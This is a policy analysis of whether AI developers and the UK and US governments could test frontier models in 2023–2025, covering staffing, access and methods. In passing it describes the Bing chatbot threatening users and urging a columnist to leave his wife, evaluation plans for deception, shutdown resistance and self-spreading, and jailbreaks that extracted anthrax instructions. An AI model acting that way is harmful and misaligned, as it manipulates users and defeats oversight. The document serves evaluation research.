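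Anthropic reported that current models could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level information, though not often in most of the areas it studied. It thought an attacker could work faster with the models than with the internet alone, though probably only slightly, and that serious risks might arrive in two to three years. It also found that changing how the models were trained and filtering their replies reduced the danger.

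The evidence for the speed-up was incomplete. Anthropic listed a comparison between language models and search engines among the experiments it still wanted to run. An experienced biologist's judgement that a reply would help an attacker is valuable evidence, but it doesn't measure how much the reply would help.

Anthropic later ran small controlled studies. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, written after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, reports that novices with the model did somewhat better on a weapons-related task than those without it. Even the best plan from a participant with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. This doesn't show what the same study would have found in early 2023, but Claude was much weaker then.

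Anthropic said it was briefing governments on the details of its biosecurity work, so officials could learn about the risks without running their own tests. However, they would have had to take the results largely on trust. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce warned that without neutral testers, AI companies risked "marking their own homework".

### Google and DeepMind

DeepMind had tested a chatbot called Sparrow, which it described in September 2022 but never released. It gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as not making threats, and asked people to try to get the chatbot to break them. They succeeded about 8 per cent of the time. OpenAI's staff knew of this research, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites as related to the rubric method they used to train GPT-4.

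Google's technical report on PaLM 2, from May 2023, concentrated on toxic language, social bias and whether the model repeated its training data. These are useful to measure in a product, but they reveal little about whether PaLM 2 could help someone build a weapon.

The company's best-known work on dangerous abilities that spring was a plan for tests. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities that developers should look for, including deception, political strategy, building new AI systems and spreading without human control, which ARC had tested. They also called for "alignment evaluations" to test whether a model was inclined to use such abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown.

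Under this plan, a developer would first test weaker models to predict what a larger one might do. It would test the larger model at intervals during training, then again before and after release. Outside researchers and auditors would run their own tests. If the results were worrying, the developer should delay the work, change its training methods or build a weaker model.

The plan did not include scores for any Google model. DeepMind's safety researchers may have had unpublished results, but the plan shows only that they had thought carefully about what to test. Phuong and colleagues published results the following year from tests of Google's Gemini models in five areas, including persuasion, cybersecurity and weapons, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of the risks from AI agents.

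### How many people worked on safety evaluation?

None of the four companies published a count of its safety evaluation staff. OpenAI came closest, because the GPT-4 report credits people by task. Seven employees led parts of the safety and social impact testing, and 24 appear under "safety and policy evaluations". Another list names 62 employees who tried to make the model misbehave. Thirteen of them are also among the 24, so the two lists together name 73 people.

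Some of the 73 were probably engineers who spent an afternoon attacking the model. At a guess, between 10 and 25 people did substantial safety evaluation for GPT-4. The report names only one employee, Sarah Shoker, under red-teaming for weapons proliferation and national security, so outside experts were probably essential there.

| Company | Published evidence | Rough estimate of evaluators |
|---|---|---|
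| OpenAI | 7 leaders, 24 named evaluators, 73 people including in-house testers | 10–25, with up to about 70 helping |
| Anthropic | 11 core contributors and 36 authors on the 2022 red-teaming study | 10–35 |
| DeepMind | 10 authors of the May 2023 plan | No sound basis for one |
| Google | None | No sound basis for one |

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker than the one for OpenAI. The study's 36 authors include the chief executive and people who mainly built models, and some evaluators may have joined later. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* names six teams that worked on safety and related subjects but gives no numbers. Several of DeepMind's ten authors worked on policy or ethics, so counting them all as evaluators would be misleading.

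Even the low estimates are far higher than the number at Britain's technology department, which had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023. NIST's roughly 22 AI positions look comparable to OpenAI's 24 named evaluators, but much of NIST's AI work didn't involve language models. OpenAI's evaluators could also ask the people who had built GPT-4 how it worked.

### What went wrong with Bing

The chatbot Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 was an early public example of how much testing could miss. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that the chatbot had been running on a version of GPT-4.

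OpenAI had by then been testing GPT-4 for about half a year, and it later thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for their help with safe deployment. It is unclear how much of OpenAI's safety training was in the version Microsoft used. The failure may therefore be better evidence about Microsoft's decision to launch than about OpenAI's tests.

Microsoft said the trouble tended to arise in conversations of 15 or more questions, and soon limited users to five per session. Evaluators could easily have missed such failures. In Anthropic's crowdworker study, for instance, most conversations lasted one to four turns. Bing also had instructions from Microsoft and access to web pages, so evaluators could not have tested the product by testing GPT-4 alone.

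The episode shows that two of the best-equipped companies in the world could release a model whose ordinary behaviour surprised them, though it does not prove that Bing could have helped anyone commit a serious crime.

### No published rule for stopping a release

In early 2023 none of the four developers had said publicly which test results would make it hold back a model. OpenAI wrote that above a "safety critical threshold", developers should require assurance that a model was safe enough, but did not say where that threshold was. Shevlane and colleagues suggested delaying or pausing training if results were sufficiently concerning, without specifying how concerning they had to be.

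This gave the developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI had hired forecasters to predict how its approach to launching GPT-4 would affect competition between AI companies. The forecasters thought that waiting another six months would reduce the risk of a race that lowered safety standards. OpenAI did not wait. The forecasts were experimental and it had other things to consider, but it had not told outsiders in advance what would change its mind.

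A company can have private rules, and OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4 suggest that it was willing to delay a release. But outsiders could not check whether the company had followed a rule it never published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic has pointed out that every safety framework a frontier developer has published since then mentions biological risks.

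### Was the gap narrower in method?

The developers had far more access and staff than the two governments, but their methods for testing the most dangerous abilities were, for the most part, not much better. OpenAI and Anthropic hired experts, gave them a model with few safeguards and asked them what they thought of it. The governments could have done the same, and they employed weapons scientists who knew things the companies' experts did not.

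Some officials also understood what was missing from the developers' work. The Competition and Markets Authority's behavioural specialists, for example, had some experience of experiments on people, and could have pointed out that the weapons tests needed novices and a control group. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains that human testers are useful when there is no reliable benchmark and nobody yet has enough experience to know what a good one would measure. In early 2023, nobody inside or outside the companies had such a benchmark or that experience.

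Much of the method was also public. Anthropic released its crowdworkers' conversations along with its instructions and analysis, and DeepMind had published its work on Sparrow. Some of the people who knew the methods best worked outside the developers. ARC had run the most unusual test of GPT-4, and by September 2023 its evaluators were helping the British taskforce.

The argument is less convincing for everyday harms. OpenAI tested for hate speech and criminal advice by using automated classifiers and repeatedly comparing versions of a model, and it trained the model to refuse using prompts from its customers. No government had those versions or those prompts. A team given GPT-4-early might have copied the classifiers within months, but it would have had to learn by trial and error what OpenAI's staff had learned from GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

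The choice of method also depends partly on access to the model. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace a developer's own evaluations, because its researchers know how the model was built and can examine it more deeply than an API allows. Several of them worked for developers, but ARC's experience supports their view. ARC knew that fine-tuning GPT-4 might change the results of its tests, but it could not fine-tune the model. Even if the British government had hired all of ARC's evaluators in February 2023, they would still have needed OpenAI's permission to do so.

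## How reliable is this picture, and which shortage was hardest to fix?

The evidence is fairly strong that neither government could do much to test frontier models in early 2023, although the best-known statements of this claim came from people with something to gain. The shortage of staff mattered most at first, because any customer could already use GPT-4. The lack of access to unreleased models was harder to fix, because the companies decided who got access.

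### Schmidt, Anthropic and Hogarth

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the most sweeping claim. Speaking about regulation, he told NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023, "There's no one in the government who could get it right," as Futurism reports. He wanted the leading companies to agree on limits among themselves and thought premature government rules would be too restrictive, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (Hetzner, 2023).

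A month earlier, Schmidt had said only that "very few people in government" understood AI (Fortune, 2023). This weaker claim is much easier to believe, and he was in a good position to know because he had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence until 2021. But someone who wants companies to set their own rules benefits if the public thinks officials are incompetent. And even if nobody in government could have written good regulations, some officials could still have run a benchmark.

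In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce quoted Schmidt's remark on American television as a summary of what governments could do at the frontier, without mentioning that he had been arguing against regulation. He was presumably talking about the US government, so his remark does not independently support what Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, found in Britain.

Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the government, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The sale removed the obvious financial conflict, but he still wanted his taskforce to look successful. His finding that DSIT had employed one frontier AI researcher is more reliable than Schmidt's remark because he named the department, the person and the date, which others could check.

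Anthropic's interest was less direct. Its co-founder Jack Clark told VentureBeat that funding NIST was something the government could do at once without "anything too wild". Other people were calling for a pause in AI development or a new regulator, either of which might have cost Anthropic far more than a voluntary test at NIST. This is a reason to be careful with the company's recommendation, though the staff numbers in it match NIST's budget documents.

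Schmidt wanted industry to set the limits, Hogarth wanted recruits and Anthropic wanted a bigger NIST. They all gained from stressing the government's weakness, so their agreement is only modest evidence that it was weak. Documents written for other purposes, such as NIST's lists of jobs it wanted to fill, are better evidence.

### Adding up years of experience

The taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June 2023 to 150 by the end of October. Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), gives a total of 168 by January 2024 and calls this the organisation's "core KPI", or main performance measure.

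Hogarth didn't explain in his reports which jobs counted as frontier experience. By February 2024 he had 23 technical researchers. If they accounted for all 168 years, they averaged just over seven years each and had typically started in about 2016. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so much of their experience must have been with smaller models or other kinds of AI. That experience was still valuable, but the total overstates how familiar the team could have been with models like GPT-4.

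It is also unclear how Hogarth counted part-time staff such as Yarin Gal, who kept his post at Oxford. Some early recruits soon left. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped plan the research, had returned to his university by February. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI whose appointment Hogarth had announced in October, was no longer going to be a research director.

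Counting completed tests would have been more informative, because it measures work done rather than the qualifications of the people doing it. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024) reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models. This measure is also imperfect, because a quick benchmark counts as much as a long study.

### Did the taskforce undervalue other skills?

Hogarth's total would not have counted a scientist who had studied dangerous viruses for 20 years, a lawyer who specialised in discrimination, or one of the CMA's behavioural researchers. Yet Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, told MPs on 8 November that companies could not adequately test for some national security risks because they lacked knowledge of the most extreme cyber and biological threats (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*,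 2023). The institute came to rely on this kind of knowledge. Ilott and Leung describe tests in which specialists in particular threats questioned a model in depth, alongside automated benchmarks and uplift studies.

Testing for social harms also requires skills other than engineering. At the summit, the taskforce showed a model giving less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. An engineer can easily send a model the same question with different clues about the user, but someone has to choose clues that real people would give and judge when the advice is worse rather than just different.

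The total also left out most of DSIT's AI staff. At another session in December 2023, Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, told the same MPs that about 120 of the department's staff, who numbered a little over 2,000, worked in dedicated AI teams (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Her figure is consistent with Hogarth's count for June because it covers a later date and people with many kinds of job.

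In February 2024 a House of Lords committee argued that British policy focused too narrowly on AI safety and should pay more attention to the technology's opportunities and to near-term security and social risks (Research Live, *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords*, 2024). When MPs had earlier asked officials about organisations that felt excluded from the summit, Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, answered that reporters had "massively oversold" the divide between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about catastrophes. Hogarth had written that he did not mean to diminish the rest of DSIT. When he announced Chowdhury's departure, he also announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford cognitive neuroscientist, would lead work on AI's effects on society.

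Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that in 2025 the British and American institutes narrowed their work to security and pushed out expertise on fairness and bias. This criticism is harder to apply to 2023, because she describes the British institute's original remit as broad.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that governments need many more technical experts but should not expect technical solutions alone to work. For example, they point out that fairness in an AI system has no generally accepted definition, so a tester must make a value judgement before measuring it.

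The critics are right that years of frontier experience are a poor measure of a government's overall ability to test AI. Their case against hiring machine learning researchers first is weaker, because both governments already employed weapons scientists and specialists in consumer harm. Those experts mainly lacked a colleague who could get a model to perform at its best.

### Staff, money and compute

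The British government's later tests of models already on sale suggest that in early 2023 it mainly lacked researchers and tests. In April 2024 the AI Safety Institute tested several public models for skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, for their ability to act on their own, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. A year earlier, the government could have bought access to GPT-4, needed little computing power to test it through an API, and had committed £100 million to the taskforce. But in April 2023 DSIT did not have the institute's researchers or the tests they later wrote, which took thousands of hours, according to Ilott and Leung.

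The institute also found that even basic jailbreaks could get past the models' safeguards. Two years later, according to The New York Times, its researchers were using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. A skilled team in early 2023 might therefore have learned a lot about GPT-4's dangerous abilities without a special version of the model, as long as OpenAI did not close its account.

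Money was not the main problem in Britain, where ministers had committed the £100 million before the taskforce had a research team. Mian told MPs that this sum covered the current financial year and the next. That is about £50 million a year, well above the £20 million implied by Neil Lawrence's evidence to the Lords. The British institute had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), though TIME may have compared two years of British funding with one year of American. A lack of money probably did more harm in the US, but the American institute still tested two models before their release in late 2024, so the tests did not need a budget as large as Britain's.

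Computing power mattered even less for these tests. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer that the government planned for Bristol, did not yet exist at the end of October 2023. About three months later, Hogarth reported that the institute had started testing models before release, and TIME reports that it tested such models on the companies' own machines. The taskforce wanted Isambard-AI for research that needed more computing power.

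### Early access took longer

After Sunak announced the companies' pledge in June 2023, the UK government asked them for their models' weights. The companies refused, according to TIME. Officials decided they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

The two sides also had to agree on secrecy. The companies promised not to log the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. They could instead ask about a harmless virus, assuming that a model able to design a good experiment with it could do the same with a dangerous one. This was a practical workaround for a problem any government team would have faced in early 2023, but it could not show whether a model could reveal a particular secret about a weapon.

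Clifford told MPs that governments should at least be able to test a model in the form the public would use. For a chatbot, that meant a chat interface. If a company planned to let customers fine-tune a model or download its weights, testers would need to be able to do the same. This is a sensible minimum, but it would not give testers a version of a chatbot without its refusals. In November 2023, five months after the pledge, officials were still negotiating the detailed agreements with the three companies, and Clifford acknowledged that companies could abandon their summit commitments.

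Hogarth wrote on 5 February 2024 that the institute had started pre-deployment testing on "models from leading AI companies", but its next progress report, in May, mentioned only one frontier model that it had tested before release. The institute may have started testing several models and completed only one, or Hogarth may have overstated the number. Also in May, MPs praised the institute's "impressive and growing team", as Tech Monitor reports, but they were concerned by suggestions that it could not get some developers' models before release, according to Wired-Gov.

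The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, a year after the pledge, Clark said in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because a company can give early access only when it has a new model. But Anthropic had released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, when the British institute already had more than 20 researchers. By April, only Google DeepMind had reportedly given early access to a model.

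Hogarth had called recruitment the hardest part of building the taskforce, though Mian told MPs that he had been "pleasantly surprised" by the quality of the recruits. Hogarth made his comment before the companies had finished negotiating access, and he had little reason to complain about them in public because he had no legal power to make them cooperate. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies. Official reports may therefore understate how much trouble officials had getting access.

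Recruitment remained difficult. The New York Times reports that in 2026 the institute paid most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages. But the government had built a team within months by offering an attractive job. It could not give itself early access to models, however many people it hired. According to TIME, in January 2025 the institute still lacked the access needed to study frontier models' weights, as well as the right expertise and infrastructure.

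### When the US started testing

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist body starts work | June 2023 | November 2023 |
| Companies promise access | June 2023 | August 2024 |
| First known test of a model before release | By 5 February 2024 | Before 22 October 2024 |

The American dates are for the US AI Safety Institute. Its first published pre-release test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024) says the US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". They also tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

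The UK therefore started such tests several months before the US, and about half of its lead came from setting up a specialist body earlier. This comparison leaves out the US nuclear weapons agency, which began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, after the model's public release. The US already had weapons scientists and supercomputers before GPT-4 came out, so neither was enough to start a testing program.

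### What the later growth cannot prove

Political circumstances changed between early 2023 and these tests. In its plan for the institute, the UK government called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". In May 2023, TIME reports, Sunak asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in person for early access. A junior minister asking in 2022 might not have got a meeting. The taskforce's rapid growth shows what a government could do in the second half of 2023 with the prime minister's support, but it is weaker evidence of what either government could have done a year earlier.

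The shortages are also hard to separate from one another. Researchers had more reason to join a team that could expect early access to models, and the companies may have been more willing to share models with former colleagues whose work they respected.

Even with more staff and better access, the institute could not rule out every risk. Irving told TIME that some of the experiments that would give more confidence could be done only inside the companies.
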